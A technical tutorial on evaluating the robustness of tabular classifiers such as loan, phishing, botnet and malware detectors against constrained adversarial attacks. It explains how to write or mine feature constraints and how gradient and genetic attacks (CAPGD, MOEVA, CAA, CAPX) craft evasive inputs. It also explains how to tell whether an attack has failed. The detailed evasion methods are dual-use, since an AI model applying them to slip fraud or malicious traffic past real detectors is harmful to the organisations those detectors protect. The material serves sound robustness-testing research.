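The most dependable source of rules is the code that computes the features. If the code computes a feature by adding mortgage debt to card debt, that equation is a rule and doesn't have to be inferred from examples. Standards and file specifications are the next most dependable source. For the Malware dataset, Simonetto and colleagues used Microsoft's description of the Windows program format to identify 88 features that an attacker cannot change. They took the relations between features from the original program files and from files altered by AIMED, a tool that disguises malware without removing its harmful effect.

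Hand-written rules can be very accurate. Ben-Tov and colleagues list nine, four for a bank-marketing dataset and five for their phishing pages, and each holds for between 99.8 and 100 per cent of real rows. The bank rules come from earlier work by two members of the team.

However, such a list is slow to write, and its author cannot show that it is complete. The evaluator may also lack the documents. The phishing dataset came without the code that extracts its features, so Ben-Tov and colleagues had to write their own before they could test real pages. Any difference between their code and the original would make the rules slightly wrong.

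Some rules that look like expert knowledge come from the data. The LCLD bounds, for example, are the smallest and largest values in a training set of 915,000 loans. An applicant with a higher income than anyone in that set is unusual but possible, yet the bound excludes them. A published limit, such as the lender's maximum loan, is better where one exists.

### Learning rules by elimination

In *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021) learned rules with an algorithm that Leslie Valiant published in 1984. Ben-Tov and colleagues reimplemented the method.

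1. Sort the values of each continuous feature into a few bins.
2. List every possible clause that names one value for each feature, such as "age is in bin 2, or job is student, or balance is in bin 4". A row satisfies a clause if it matches at least one of the named values.
3. Go through the training rows and delete every clause that any row breaks.

The remaining clauses form the rule set. The list starts with 4¹¹ (about 4.2 million) clauses for 11 features of four values each, and would start with about a trillion for 20 such features. Letting a clause name several values per feature would make the rules more expressive, but the list would grow too fast to be practical.

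The method can delete a false clause only if some training row contradicts it. Sheatsley and colleagues show that false clauses therefore survive unless the training data contain every possible row. They also describe a rule set so strict that it accepts only the training rows. An attacker would then have to submit a training row, and the only "adversarial examples" would be training rows the model already misclassifies. They therefore argue for the most general rule set, the one that accepts the most rows, because it represents the worst-case attacker.

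In their analysis, the learned rules can be too strict but never too lenient, so any row they accept obeys the true constraints. But when Ben-Tov and colleagues deliberately broke known rules in the bank data, the learned rules caught only 7.9 per cent of the damaged rows. The guarantee assumes that the candidate clauses can express the true constraints, and in the practical version of the method they probably cannot. A row breaks one of that version's clauses only if none of the 11 features matches the value the clause names for it. The learned rules also cannot detect changes within a bin, so they cannot distinguish instalments of $222 and $332 if both fall in the same bin.

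Sheatsley and colleagues also concluded that constraints make models harder to attack, reporting that attacks on the phishing data succeeded at most 60 per cent of the time. In 2025, Ben-Tov and colleagues reached a success rate of 87.6 per cent with the same type of constraints and a better attack. Much of the apparent protection therefore came from the weakness of the older attacks.

### Mining denial constraints

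CaFA uses rules of another kind, denial constraints, which database researchers developed to find errors in tables. A denial constraint is a list of comparisons between two rows that must not all be true at once. The botnet flow gives an example. For any two real flows, it cannot happen that flow A has

- more connections than flow B,
- at least as many bytes per connection, and
- no more total bytes.

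To test an altered row, the evaluator substitutes it for A and a training row for B. With (100, 500, 50,000) as the training row, the impossible flow (120, 500, 50,000) breaks the rule. The flow (120, 500, 55,000) passes, although it is also impossible because its total should be 60,000. A second training row of (115, 490, 56,350) would catch it. These comparisons approximate multiplication with a step function, and more training rows make the steps finer.

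Ben-Tov and colleagues mine their rules with an existing program, FastADC, which searches the training data for denial constraints. It tolerates a small share of violations, which they limit to 1 per cent, so that a few corrupt records don't eliminate a useful rule. They then rank 10,000 of the mined rules, favouring those that are short, well supported by the data and seldom broken. Finally, they keep the top-ranked rules and choose the training rows to compare against, preferring rows for which clean data rarely break the rule.

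The team measured the quality of a rule set on 1,500 unaltered rows of the bank data. What they call completeness is the share of these rows that pass every rule. To measure soundness, they took the rows that passed, changed a value in each to break one of the four hand-written rules, and counted how many of the altered rows the mined set rejected. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, is high only when both are high, so a set cannot score well by accepting or rejecting every row.

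| Rule set for the bank data | Number of rules | Clean rows that pass (%) | Damaged rows caught (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elimination method | 51,000 | 99.1 | 7.9 | 14.7 |
| Denial constraints, small set | 100 | 99.1 | 7.1 | 13.3 |
| Denial constraints, chosen set | 5,000 | 88.3 | 75.1 | 81.2 |
| Denial constraints, large set | 3.5 million | 14.4 | 100.0 | 25.2 |

The chosen set catches damaged rows much better than the elimination method, but it also rejects nearly 12 per cent of real customers. Each rule passes almost all the data, but the small error rates of 5,000 rules add up. The same configuration rejected 4.6 per cent of clean rows in the phishing data and 15.3 per cent in a census dataset.

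The choice of rule set greatly affects the robustness figure. CaFA found valid adversarial examples for about 78 per cent of the bank rows with a rule set that had an F1 score of 13 per cent, but for about 30 per cent with one that scored 80 per cent. Part of the drop is a correction, because the stricter set excludes impossible rows that the lenient one allowed. Another part must come from excluding rows that could exist. The experiment doesn't show how large each part is, so the 30 per cent figure may understate what a real attacker could do.

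The method also scales poorly. FastADC's running time grows exponentially with the number of comparisons it may use, so Ben-Tov and colleagues allowed comparisons only within the same feature, such as one row's age with another's. On the bank data, with 11 features and six comparison signs, this allows at most 66 comparisons, whereas comparing across features as well would allow 726. The CTU data, with 756 features, would have up to 4,536 even under the restriction. The number of checks also grows with the number of training rows used in the comparison, because each rule must be checked against every one of them. The chosen set used a single training row per rule, so each staircase had only one step.

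The mined rules missed some dependencies in the phishing data. The team took 11 real phishing pages, ran several attacks on their features and tried to edit each page by hand to match the result. Up to about 55 per cent of the pages evaded the detector after editing. Adding the mined rules did not raise this share above what the attack achieved by only minimising the number of features it changed. The rules captured that an address cannot contain more digits than characters, but they missed subtler relations between the proportions of different kinds of link. Eleven pages are too few to rank the attacks precisely, but they show that a row can pass thousands of mined rules and still describe a page nobody can build.

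### Learning linear rules from normal data

Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation*, use linear algebra instead. They stack the normal training rows into a matrix X and look for a list of weights c, not all zero, such that Xc = 0. If total debt is always mortgage debt plus card debt, the weights (1, −1, −1) on those three columns give zero for every row. The weighted sum for an altered row must then stay below the average for normal rows plus one standard deviation.

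The method is fast and needs no expert, which makes it attractive for industrial plants with many sensors. Nishad and colleagues relied on it alone for two datasets from water treatment and water distribution. In the treatment plant, the weighted sum averaged 0.0098 for normal training rows and 0.1658 for anomalous ones. In the distribution plant, the averages were 0.0098 and 0.2313. On LCLD, both classes averaged 0.0033.

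The gap between normal and anomalous rows, which they present as evidence that the rule is meaningful, is a warning sign if the rule is meant to test which inputs could exist. Anomalous readings come from real sensors, so a rule that excludes them does not hold for every real input. It describes what a second detector would accept, which is a reasonable requirement if the plant runs one. The LCLD result is consistent with a true arithmetic identity, which would hold for borrowers who default as well as those who repay.

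The procedure has other weaknesses. It finds only linear relations, though taking logarithms would turn a product such as total bytes = connections × bytes per connection into a sum. Nishad and colleagues suggest adding all the weight lists into a single rule, but then errors can cancel. For example, a row whose debts are $100 too high and whose income components are $100 too low could pass. They set only an upper limit, so a large negative error also passes. If the weighted sums follow a bell curve, about 16 per cent of normal rows lie above a limit of one standard deviation.

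### Hard rules and mere correlations

Two of the hand-written bank rules state correlations as if they were constraints. One requires students to be single and no older than 35, and 99.8 per cent of rows satisfy it. The other requires administrative staff to have secondary education as their highest level, and every row satisfies it. But a customer could be a married student of 40 or a clerk with a degree. By contrast, the rule that the last campaign's outcome is "unknown" for any customer nobody contacted in it is a constraint, because it follows from what the columns mean.

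The share of rows that satisfy a rule therefore cannot show whether it is a hard constraint. The evaluator has to ask what could break the rule. It belongs in Ω, the set of constraints, if only a software fault could break it, but it is a correlation if an unusual person or machine could. This distinction also limits what the soundness figures for the bank data show, because the mined rules were scored favourably for rejecting married students as well as for rejecting contradictions.

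Correlations still matter when someone inspects the inputs, since a row can satisfy every hard rule and look bizarre. Suppose income and loan amount have a correlation of 0.9, and express each as a number of standard deviations from its mean. An applicant at (2, 2) has a high income and wants a large loan. An applicant at (2, −2) has the same income and wants a very small one. Both are 2.83 from the average applicant in a straight line. The Mahalanobis distance takes the correlation into account:

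D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ),

where μ is the average row and Σ is the matrix of variances and covariances. It gives 2.1 for the first applicant and 8.9 for the second, so it identifies the odd combination although neither value is extreme.

This distance suits data that form a single cluster. Network traffic usually forms several, and a point midway between two of them may be close to the overall average but unlike any real traffic. A density test handles this better. A simple version takes the average distance from the altered row to its ten nearest real rows and divides it by the same average computed for those neighbours. A ratio near 1 is ordinary, while a ratio of 3 means the row is isolated. The local outlier factor, a standard measure in anomaly detection, is a more refined version of this ratio.

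Both tests need care with tabular data. When an exact sum links several columns, Σ has no inverse, so the evaluator must first drop one of those columns. Categories also distort distances. When each category has its own column, switching from one to another changes two columns by 1, a distance of 1.41, which is more than moving a number across its whole rescaled range. A botnet flow that evades detection should look ordinary among all traffic, so the comparison rows should come from all traffic rather than only from botnet flows. The evaluator must also choose a cut-off, and one that 1 per cent of clean rows fail will reject 1 per cent of real inputs.

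None of these distances measures what a person would notice. In 2024, Simonetto and colleagues observed that researchers had proposed several definitions of an imperceptible change to tabular data but had not compared them with each other or checked them against human judgement.

The 2025 experiments by Ben-Tov and colleagues offer some evidence on which changes stay inconspicuous. Their attack limited each numerical change to one-thirtieth of the feature's range, then reduced the number of features changed, in some cases by half. The successful valid examples altered 15 to 30 per cent of features on average. Changing fewer features also broke fewer rules, even when the attack had no access to the rules, presumably because it disturbed fewer dependencies. One phishing page evaded detection after its address was made one character longer with one fewer digit, and a "mailto" call was added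 in code that never runs. The page looked the same as before, but the researchers judged this themselves, and a loan officer reading a form may notice different things.

A density test should produce a separate figure, the share of successful attacks that also look plausible. Adding the test to Ω would treat every unusual input as impossible, including those the deployed system accepts.

### Which way each error moves the result

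Let V be the set of altered rows within the budget that could really exist, and let A be the set of altered rows within the budget that the written rules accept. As before, R(S) is the share of inputs for which the model misclassifies no altered row in S. If the rules are too lenient, A contains all of V and possibly more, so R(A) ≤ R(V) and the model can look less robust than it is. If they are too strict, A contains only part of V and the model can look more robust than it is.

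| Error | Example | Measured robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Missing rule | nothing ties total bytes to connections | too low |
| Spurious rule | students must be single | too high |
| Bounds too narrow | no income above the training maximum | too high |
| Changeable feature marked as fixed | the applicant cannot alter the term | too high |
| Fixed feature marked as changeable | the phisher can set a search ranking | too low |
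| Tolerance too small | a rounded instalment must match exactly | too high |
| Tolerance too large | an instalment may be wrong by $110 | too low |

If the attack search is exhaustive, missing rules can make a defence look less robust than it is by allowing invalid attacks, while spurious rules can make it look more robust by excluding valid ones. A weak search misses attacks, which raises measured robustness whatever the rules. Mined rule sets usually have both missing and spurious rules, so they can cause errors in either direction.

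### Checking the rules before the attack

The evaluator should first run the rules on clean data, after the same preprocessing that the attack will use, and record how many rows fail each rule and how many fail at least one. The second number can be far larger than the count for any single rule. Every failure needs an explanation, which may be a corrupt record, a unit error or a wrong rule. The check should include rows from both classes, because a rule that only legitimate inputs satisfy detects malicious inputs instead of describing which inputs are possible.

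Passing a check against clean data gives limited assurance that a rule is correct. If none of 1,500 clean rows breaks the rule, the true rate of exceptions could still be as high as about 0.2 per cent, the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence. Attackers also look for unusual inputs, which clean data lack.

Equality checks need a tolerance because recorded values are rounded. The exact instalment on the 36-month loan is $332.1431, so the recorded $332.14 fails a strict equality test by about a third of a cent. If the monthly rate is also rounded to the nearest hundredth of a percentage point, the calculated instalment can be off by 29 cents. A tolerance of 30 cents accepts both rounding errors and still rejects the $109.70 violation. The evaluator should state the tolerance for each rule and repeat the attack with half that tolerance. If robust accuracy rises noticeably, some of the successful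 attacks relied on the wider tolerance, and the evaluator should check whether rounding could have caused their deviations from the rule.

The easiest way to find missing rules is to examine the attack's successes. If connections rise in hundreds of altered flows while total bytes stay fixed, the rule set is missing a relation. Trying to build real objects from a small sample, as Ben-Tov and colleagues did with phishing pages, can also reveal relations that nobody thought to write down. Their soundness test is useful for a rule set from any source. It breaks a relation known to be true and checks whether the result violates any of the other rules.

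The evaluator can look for spurious rules by removing one rule at a time and repeating the attack. Most removals will change little, but if removing a rule makes robust accuracy drop sharply, the result depends on that rule, and an expert should confirm that no real input could break it. Data from a later period or another organisation may include real inputs that break the rule, even if the training set had none.

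Some rules will still be doubtful, so the evaluator can run the attack twice, once with only the rules that are certainly true and once with the doubtful ones added. If the search is thorough, the first result is a lower limit on the true robustness. The second is an upper limit only if the full set of rules rules out every impossible row. The first run corresponds to the most general rule set that Sheatsley and colleagues recommend, and it is the safer one to use when deciding whether to rely on a defence.

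## Choosing attacks and making sure they work

Once the rules are written and checked, the evaluator needs an attack that can find rows that the rules allow but the model misclassifies. A poorly chosen attack can make a fragile model look robust. In 2024, Simonetto and colleagues attacked TabTransformer, a neural network designed for tables with categories, on the URL data. Before any attack, it classified 93.6 per cent of phishing rows correctly. With the same rules and budget for both attacks, CPGD, a gradient attack from 2021, lowered this only to 91.9 per cent, while an improved version called CAPGD lowered it to 10.9 per cent.

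### From PGD to CPGD

Both attacks build on projected gradient descent (PGD). It needs a model whose loss, the measure of its error, changes smoothly with the input, so it works on neural networks but not on random forests. The gradient ∇L points in the direction in which the loss L rises fastest. Each iteration takes a step that way and then returns the row to the budget if it has left it:

x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = P(x⁽ᵏ⁾ + η∇L(x⁽ᵏ⁾)).

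Here k counts the iterations, η is the step size and P is the projection onto the budget. If the budget is an L2 distance of 0.5 and a step ends 0.8 from the original row, P multiplies the whole change by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625.

PGD ignores dependencies between features. In 2021, Simonetto and colleagues tried using a mathematical solver to look for valid rows near its output. On LCLD, the solver found a valid row within the budget for only 2.43 per cent of the loans. On CTU, it found one every time, but the model classified all of them correctly.

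CPGD (constrained PGD) therefore includes the rules in the quantity it maximises. It subtracts the penalties for broken rules from the loss,

L′(x) = L(x) − Σ penalty(x, ω),

and follows the gradient of L′. For the impossible flow (120, 500, 50,000), the penalty part of the gradient raises the total bytes. It also lowers the number of connections and the bytes per connection, since these changes close the gap too, and so it may undo the change that was fooling the model. CTU has 360 rules. CPGD produced no valid success there, and Simonetto and colleagues attribute this to gradients that pull in different directions.

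CPGD also shrinks its steps on a fixed schedule,

η = ε × 10^−(1 + ⌊k/⌊K/7⌋⌋),

where K is the number of iterations and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With the 1,000 iterations of the 2021 experiments, the first 142 steps each have size ε/10, enough to cross the budget several times. The 2024 comparison allowed only 10 iterations. The steps then shrink from ε/10 to ε/100 to ε/1,000 and so on, and add up to about 0.11ε, if η sets the length of each step. CPGD would then have explored only the inner ninth of the permitted distance. Part of the gap between 91.9 and 10.9 per cent may come from this schedule, which suits long runs, and not from the use of penalties.

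### How CAPGD adapts its steps

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) identified three weaknesses of PGD on image models: its step size is fixed, it does not account for how many iterations remain, and it does not respond when progress stalls. Their attack, Auto-PGD, adjusts the step size as it runs. CAPGD (constrained adaptive PGD) applies the same method to L′ and adds a repair step.

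1. Start from the original row, and run the attack again from a random point within the budget. The random start reduces the risk of getting stuck among invalid rows.
2. Take a gradient step of size η, which begins at 2ε, the full width of the ball, and project the result onto the budget.
3. Combine three-quarters of this step with a quarter of the previous move. This is the momentum, which keeps the search from changing direction too abruptly. Project again.
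4. Repair the row by recomputing every feature that a rule defines through an equation.
5. Remember the row with the highest L′ so far.
6. At fixed checkpoints, decide whether to halve η.

In a run of 100 iterations, the checkpoints fall at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each checkpoint, the attack halves η if fewer than 75 per cent of the steps since the previous checkpoint raised L′, or if it left η unchanged at the previous checkpoint and the best L′ has not improved since.

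Anyone implementing CAPGD from the paper has to correct its momentum equation. As printed, the equation adds (1 − α)(x⁽ᵏ⁾ − x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾), with α = 0.75, although x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ is the row being computed. Auto-PGD and the algorithm in the CAPGD paper's appendix both use the previous move, x⁽ᵏ⁾ − x⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾, instead. Suppose a feature rose from 0.48 to 0.50 in the last iteration and the gradient step proposes 0.60. The correct formula gives 0.50 + 0.75 × 0.10 + 0.25 × 0.02 = 0.58. Solving the misprinted formula for x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ gives 0.56 whatever the previous move was, so it shortens the step and provides no momentum.

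The 75 per cent condition is also backwards in the paper's text, though the formula beside it is right. Croce and Hein's attack returns to the best row found so far whenever it halves the step size, but the printed CAPGD algorithm omits this return.

On the botnet flow, the repair step changes (120, 500, 50,000) to (120, 500, 60,000). The repair comes after the projection, so it can push a row back outside the budget. The evaluator must therefore check the distance again at the end.

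Simonetto and colleagues removed the attack's components one at a time. Removing the adaptive steps weakened the attack most on the WiDS data, where TabNet's robust accuracy rose from 10.2 to 42.3 per cent. Removing the repair raised TabNet's robust accuracy on LCLD from 6.3 to 30.4 per cent but had little effect on URL or WiDS. This is probably because LCLD has equations to repair, such as the instalment formula, whereas a rule like "the hostname is no longer than the address" does not determine either value.

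### Genetic search with MOEVA

CAPGD changed no predictions on CTU. MOEVA is a genetic search that Simonetto and colleagues introduced in 2021 under the name MoEvA2. It needs only the model's predicted probabilities, so it also works on random forests. It keeps a population of altered rows and gives each row three scores, where lower is better: the predicted probability of the critical class, the distance from the original row and the total penalty.

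The population begins as identical copies of the original row, which already satisfies the rules. In each generation, MOEVA swaps stretches of columns between pairs of rows and randomly changes some of the features the attacker controls. It then keeps the best of the old and new rows.

One row is better than another only if it is at least as good on all three scores and better on at least one. For example, if a valid row has a probability of 0.7 and an invalid row at the same distance has 0.2, neither is better, so both can survive. Later generations may then combine the change that fools the model with values that satisfy the rules. When too many rows survive, the search favours a varied selection.

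Swapping columns can itself break a rule. Suppose the parents are (120, 500, 60,000) and (100, 440, 44,000). A child that takes its connections from the first parent and its other values from the second is (120, 440, 44,000), but its total should be 120 × 440 = 52,800. The penalty score counts against such a child without removing it immediately.

This flexibility takes a lot of computation. The 2024 experiments ran 100 generations with 100 new rows in each, or about 10,000 model evaluations for every original row. By comparison, CAPGD with 10 iterations and two starting points needs about 20 gradient calculations.

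### Combining the two in CAA

CAA (constrained adaptive attack) runs CAPGD on every row, then MOEVA on the rows where CAPGD failed. Its final check includes the perturbation budget, so it catches rows that the repair step pushed over that limit. In the 2023 preprint by Simonetto and colleagues, CAA also included CPGD. The 2024 version dropped CPGD because CAPGD had succeeded on all 132 original rows where CPGD did, and on thousands more.

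The table shows the robust accuracy, in per cent, of models with ordinary training on the critical class, against attacks with an L2 budget of 0.5 (Simonetto and colleagues, 2024).

| Data and model | No attack | CPGD | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL, TabTransformer | 93.6 | 91.9 | 10.9 | 18.2 | 8.9 |
| URL, VIME | 92.5 | 90.7 | 56.3 | 56.5 | 49.5 |
| LCLD, TabTransformer | 69.5 | 69.5 | 27.1 | 10.7 | 7.9 |
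| LCLD, VIME | 67.0 | 67.0 | 2.6 | 24.1 | 2.4 |
| CTU, TabNet | 96.1 | 96.1 | 96.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| CTU, STG | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 |
| WiDS, TabNet | 79.7 | 76.0 | 10.2 | 13.9 | 5.3 |

Gradient attacks alone make TabNet look almost perfectly robust on CTU, even though a valid adversarial example exists for every row. On LCLD, adding gradient attacks to MOEVA removes about nine-tenths of the accuracy that VIME keeps under MOEVA alone. On URL, gradient attacks and MOEVA reduce VIME's accuracy by almost the same amount but succeed on partly different rows, so using both lowers it about 7 percentage points further than using either alone.

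The comparison included a third kind of attack, BF\*, which searches the possible changes best-first. Across the 20 combinations of data and model, it found adversarial examples for only five rows that both CAPGD and MOEVA had missed. On one model, STG on LCLD, those few rows gave BF\* a slightly better result than CAA (53.0 against 53.6 per cent, where lower is better).

Simonetto and colleagues propose CAA as the minimum test for any new tabular defence. Croce and Hein had already proposed AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, for the same role with images. They tested more than 50 image models with it and measured lower robust accuracy than published for nearly all of them, including 13 where it was more than 10 points lower. AutoAttack does not suit most tabular tests because it cannot handle relations between features. One of its loss functions also uses the model's third-highest class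 score, which a two-class detector does not have.

### Attacks that move dependent features together

FENCE, which Alesia Chernikova and Alina Oprea introduced in 2019, groups features that depend on one another into families. As Simonetto and colleagues describe it, each iteration picks the feature with the largest gradient, changes it and the rest of its family, and adjusts the values until they are feasible. Connections, bytes per connection and total bytes would form one family. Raising the number of connections from 100 to 120 then raises total bytes to 60,000 in the same step, and no penalty lowers the number of connections again. However, someone must write the update for each family, and the published program is closely tied to botnet data.

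CaFA, the system by Ben-Tov and colleagues, avoids this work by using its mined rules. It runs a version of PGD adapted to tables, then projects the result onto the rules. The projection can reverse the misclassification, as happened with the solver in 2021, but CaFA still found valid adversarial examples for about 30 per cent of the bank rows under its stricter rule set. An evaluator using such a method should record how many rows fool the model before and after the projection. A large drop means the attack needs to take the rules into account earlier.

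Problem-space attacks on software mostly add content to a file, and the attacker has to check that the altered file still works. Researchers have run genetic searches on PDF documents and Windows programs, using a checker to confirm that the altered files remained valid. MOEVA relies on the written rules instead. Scano and colleagues compare execution logs, and their check is the better model for software.

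### Attacks from 2025

In October 2025, Nishad and colleagues published two attacks that change the weight of each rule during the search. CPGD gives every penalty the same weight throughout. Their method gives each rule two weights, λ and ρ. If v is the amount by which the altered row breaks the rule, the objective that the attack minimises includes

λv + (ρ/2)v².

After each step, λ rises by ρv, and at regular intervals ρ grows for every rule that the row still breaks. A rule that stays broken gains influence until the search has to address it. Misclassification is another requirement with its own weights.

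One of the attacks, CAPX, searches for a universal perturbation, a single list of changes that it adds to every row. Once an attacker has prepared this list, they can apply it to new inputs without computing a new one. The table gives CAPX's success rate, in per cent, on 3,000 unseen rows, beside those of two older universal attacks: ConAML, which handles linear rules, and UAP, which does not account for any rules.

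| Data | CAPX | ConAML | UAP | Time, CAPX | Time, ConAML |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD, loans | 2.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 18.5 s | 843 s |
| IDS, network traffic | 58.3 | 10.3 | 4.4 | 7.3 s | 415 s |
| IoMT, medical devices | 75.4 | 35.1 | 0.0 | 3.6 s | 416 s |
| SWaT, water treatment | 49.6 | 10.7 | 0.0 | 2.6 s | 458 s |
| WADI, water distribution | 12.2 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 3.3 s | 415 s |

The low figure for LCLD may arise because a universal change, which is the same for every row, cannot satisfy a product rule when the rows have different values. For example, adding 20 connections requires 10,000 more bytes in total if each connection carries 500 bytes, but 8,000 if each carries 400. The instalment formula for loans is also a product rule, whereas total debt is a sum, so the same change can work for every row.

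These success rates also measure a different risk from the one in the CAA experiments. Nishad and colleagues started from rows of the normal class, so a success means that the model classified normal traffic as malicious. It doesn't show that botnet traffic can evade detection.

Their other attack, CAPx with a small x, computes a separate change for each row and competes directly with MOEVA. On LCLD, which of the two did better depended on how much computation was allowed. With 300 iterations and a small population for MOEVA, CAPx succeeded on 45.2 per cent of rows and MOEVA on 19.4 per cent. With 625 iterations and a population ten times as large, MOEVA succeeded on 69.4 per cent and CAPx on 56.6 per cent, though each MOEVA iteration took 2.03 seconds against 0.33 for CAPx. On the other four datasets, their success rates in the longer test were within about 1 percentage point of each other.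 The comparison did not include CAPGD, the obvious alternative to CAPx as a fast gradient attack.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel and Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, built a universal attack on an intrusion detector trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct decisions. They enforce both simple rules for network data and mathematical relations between features. Their loss also favours perturbations whose outputs correlate closely with those of the perturbed traffic. They report that the attack outperforms four other universal attacks and two basic gradient attacks, FGSM and BIM. Both gradient attacks are older and simpler than CAPGD, so the ranking is weak evidence of how the attack would compare with CAA.

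*Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories* (June 2025) describes an attack that alternates a few PGD steps with a pass through a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from data. The model treats the damage done by PGD as noise and moves the row back towards real data. After each denoising step, the method also moves the row a distance γ along u, the direction that reduces rule violations fastest.

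The formula for γ has a term that grows with the violation, but the researchers found that giving this term almost no weight worked well. What remains is

γ = r · u,

where r is the further change that the diffusion model proposes. If r and u point in opposing directions, γ is negative and the correction makes the violation worse. A pass through the diffusion model therefore cannot replace a check of the finished row against the rules. The method can also settle on a poor solution if it starts too far from real data. And because the diffusion model has learned what typical rows look like, it may pull the attack away from unusual but possible rows, which are often the ones an attacker wants.

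### Signs that an attack is failing

When an attack finds few or no adversarial examples, the evaluator needs other evidence to tell whether the model is robust or the search was poor. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues recommended using adaptive attacks, trying several different kinds of attack and checking that each has converged. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still follows this advice for image models. When rules link the features, the evaluator also needs to check whether the adversarial examples are valid.

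The evaluator should record separately how many rows satisfy the rules, how many fool the model and how many do both. In the 2021 tests by Simonetto and colleagues, CPGD produced valid rows for 61.68 per cent of the loans and rows that fooled the model for 22.03 per cent, but rows that did both for only 9.85 per cent. If the two outcomes had been independent, the overlap would have been about 13.6 per cent, so valid rows seem to have been less likely to fool the model. On CTU, 17.57 per cent of rows fooled the model but none were valid, so the attack's success rate of zero is not evidence that the network was robust.

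**More iterations change the result too much or not at all.** The next table shows robust accuracy (%) under CAA as MOEVA runs for more iterations.

| Data and model | 50 generations | 100 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTU, RLN | 95.8 | 94.0 | 24.1 | 0.0 |
| CTU, VIME | 76.0 | 40.8 | 6.0 | 0.2 |
| URL, TabNet | 14.0 | 11.0 | 5.9 | 0.3 |
| CTU, STG | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 |
| LCLD, TabTransformer | 10.6 | 7.9 | 8.3 | 10.5 |

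RLN looks stable between 50 and 100 generations, before the collapse described earlier, so a flat result may only mean that the attack is slow to take effect. The model's probability for the critical class is a better guide because it can fall for many generations before the first prediction changes. Simonetto and colleagues saw this in a trial run on CTU in 2021.

If more iterations don't improve the results at all, the attack may never have made any progress. On CTU, raising CAPGD from 5 to 100 iterations left CAA's results unchanged for every model, though MOEVA could break three of the five. In the last row of the table, a longer search did slightly worse. Random variation may explain some of this, but MOEVA also returns only its final generation, so it could lose a success it found earlier. Storing every valid success as it occurs removes that risk.

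In the 2024 experiments, the search attack MOEVA beat the gradient attack CAPGD on eight of the 20 combinations of data and model. A gradient attack ought to do at least as well, because gradients give the attacker more information than probabilities alone. To find out why it didn't, the evaluator can run PGD without the constraints. On the 2021 CTU network, plain PGD changed every prediction, which shows that the gradients were usable and the constraints were the obstacle.

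If plain PGD fails as well, the cause may be the gradients. When a model is almost certain of the right class, the gradient of the usual loss becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero. Croce and Hein showed this on an image classifier for which PGD had found few adversarial examples. They divided the model's raw scores by a constant, which doesn't change its decisions, and PGD became far more effective. Using the difference between the two raw scores as the loss avoids this problem for a two-class detector.

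**An attack is broken if robust accuracy stays above zero under an unlimited budget.** If all d features run from 0 to 1 and can be changed freely, an attacker with an L2 budget of √d can turn any row into any other. For the 756 features of CTU, that budget is 27.5. The attacker could then copy a legitimate row that the model accepts, so robust accuracy must fall to zero.

This argument is weaker for datasets with many fixed features, such as CTU, because the attacker may be unable to produce a legitimate-looking row whatever the budget. STG, a network that learns to switch off unnecessary features, stayed at 95.3 per cent on CTU when Simonetto and colleagues raised the budget to 5. STG may rely on features the attacker can't change, or the search may have failed.

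Two experiments that need little compute can help decide whether the model is robust or the attack is too weak. In the first, the evaluator copies the changeable values from legitimate rows into the attacked row, repairs it and checks it against the rules. If even one resulting row follows the rules and fools the model, the attack missed a valid adversarial example. In the second, the evaluator sets the changeable features to many random valid values. If the model's score never changes, the model probably doesn't use those features, and its robustness is likely to be real.

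**Measured robust accuracy can wrongly rise with the budget.** Every change allowed at a small budget is also allowed at a larger one, so true robust accuracy can only fall or stay the same as the budget grows. But when the budget grew from 1 to 5 on LCLD under CAA, measured robust accuracy rose from 2.2 to 7.1 per cent for TabTransformer and from 38.5 to 48.9 per cent for STG. The attack searched the larger space less effectively, perhaps because CAPGD's first step is twice the budget. Counting any success at a small budget as a success at every larger one corrects this error.

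### An order of attacks and what it costs

The running times below are from the 2024 experiments. Each range covers five models, on 32 processor cores.

| Data | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA | BF\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL | 1–8 s | 70–165 s | 17–73 s | 27–444 s |
| LCLD | 1–5 s | 49–124 s | 10–83 s | 147–754 s |
| CTU | 4–9 s | 98–157 s | 110–182 s | 12–924 s |
| WiDS | 2–5 s | 48–77 s | 25–59 s | 440–10,472 s |

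CAA saves time where CAPGD succeeds on many rows, because fewer are left for the MOEVA search. On CTU, where CAPGD succeeds on no rows, CAA takes slightly longer than MOEVA alone. These timings suggest running the faster attacks first and using the slower ones only on the rows where those fail.

1. Run PGD without the rules to confirm that the gradients work. This takes seconds, and none of its invalid successes count towards the result.
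2. Run CAPGD from both starting points with 10 iterations and then with 100. On WiDS, the longer run lowered TabNet's accuracy under CAA from 5.3 to 1.6 per cent. For a random forest, skip these two steps and begin with the search.
3. Run MOEVA for 100 generations on the surviving rows, and keep extending it until both the number of successes and the model's probabilities stop changing. If the time grows in proportion, 1,000 generations on CTU take between 16 and 26 minutes.
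4. Try a different method, such as BF\* or CAPx, on whatever is left. A random sample of the remaining rows is enough if the method is slow, since even a few new successes show that the earlier attacks were incomplete.
5. Where the features come from files or traffic, attack a sample of real objects. At the 45 seconds per example that Dyrmishi and colleagues measured for malware in 2022, 1,000 objects take 12.5 hours.

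Each randomised attack needs several runs. On CTU, for example, VIME's robust accuracy under MOEVA was 40.8 per cent, with a spread of 4.7 points between runs. A row counts as robust only if it survives every run of every valid attack, so the final robust accuracy can be lower than the result of any single attack.

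## Testing adversarially trained models

Adversarial training runs an attack inside the training loop. The evaluator then runs another attack on the finished model, and the result depends on how the two attacks compare. The standard objective, which Madry and colleagues published for image models in 2018, is

min over θ of E[ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

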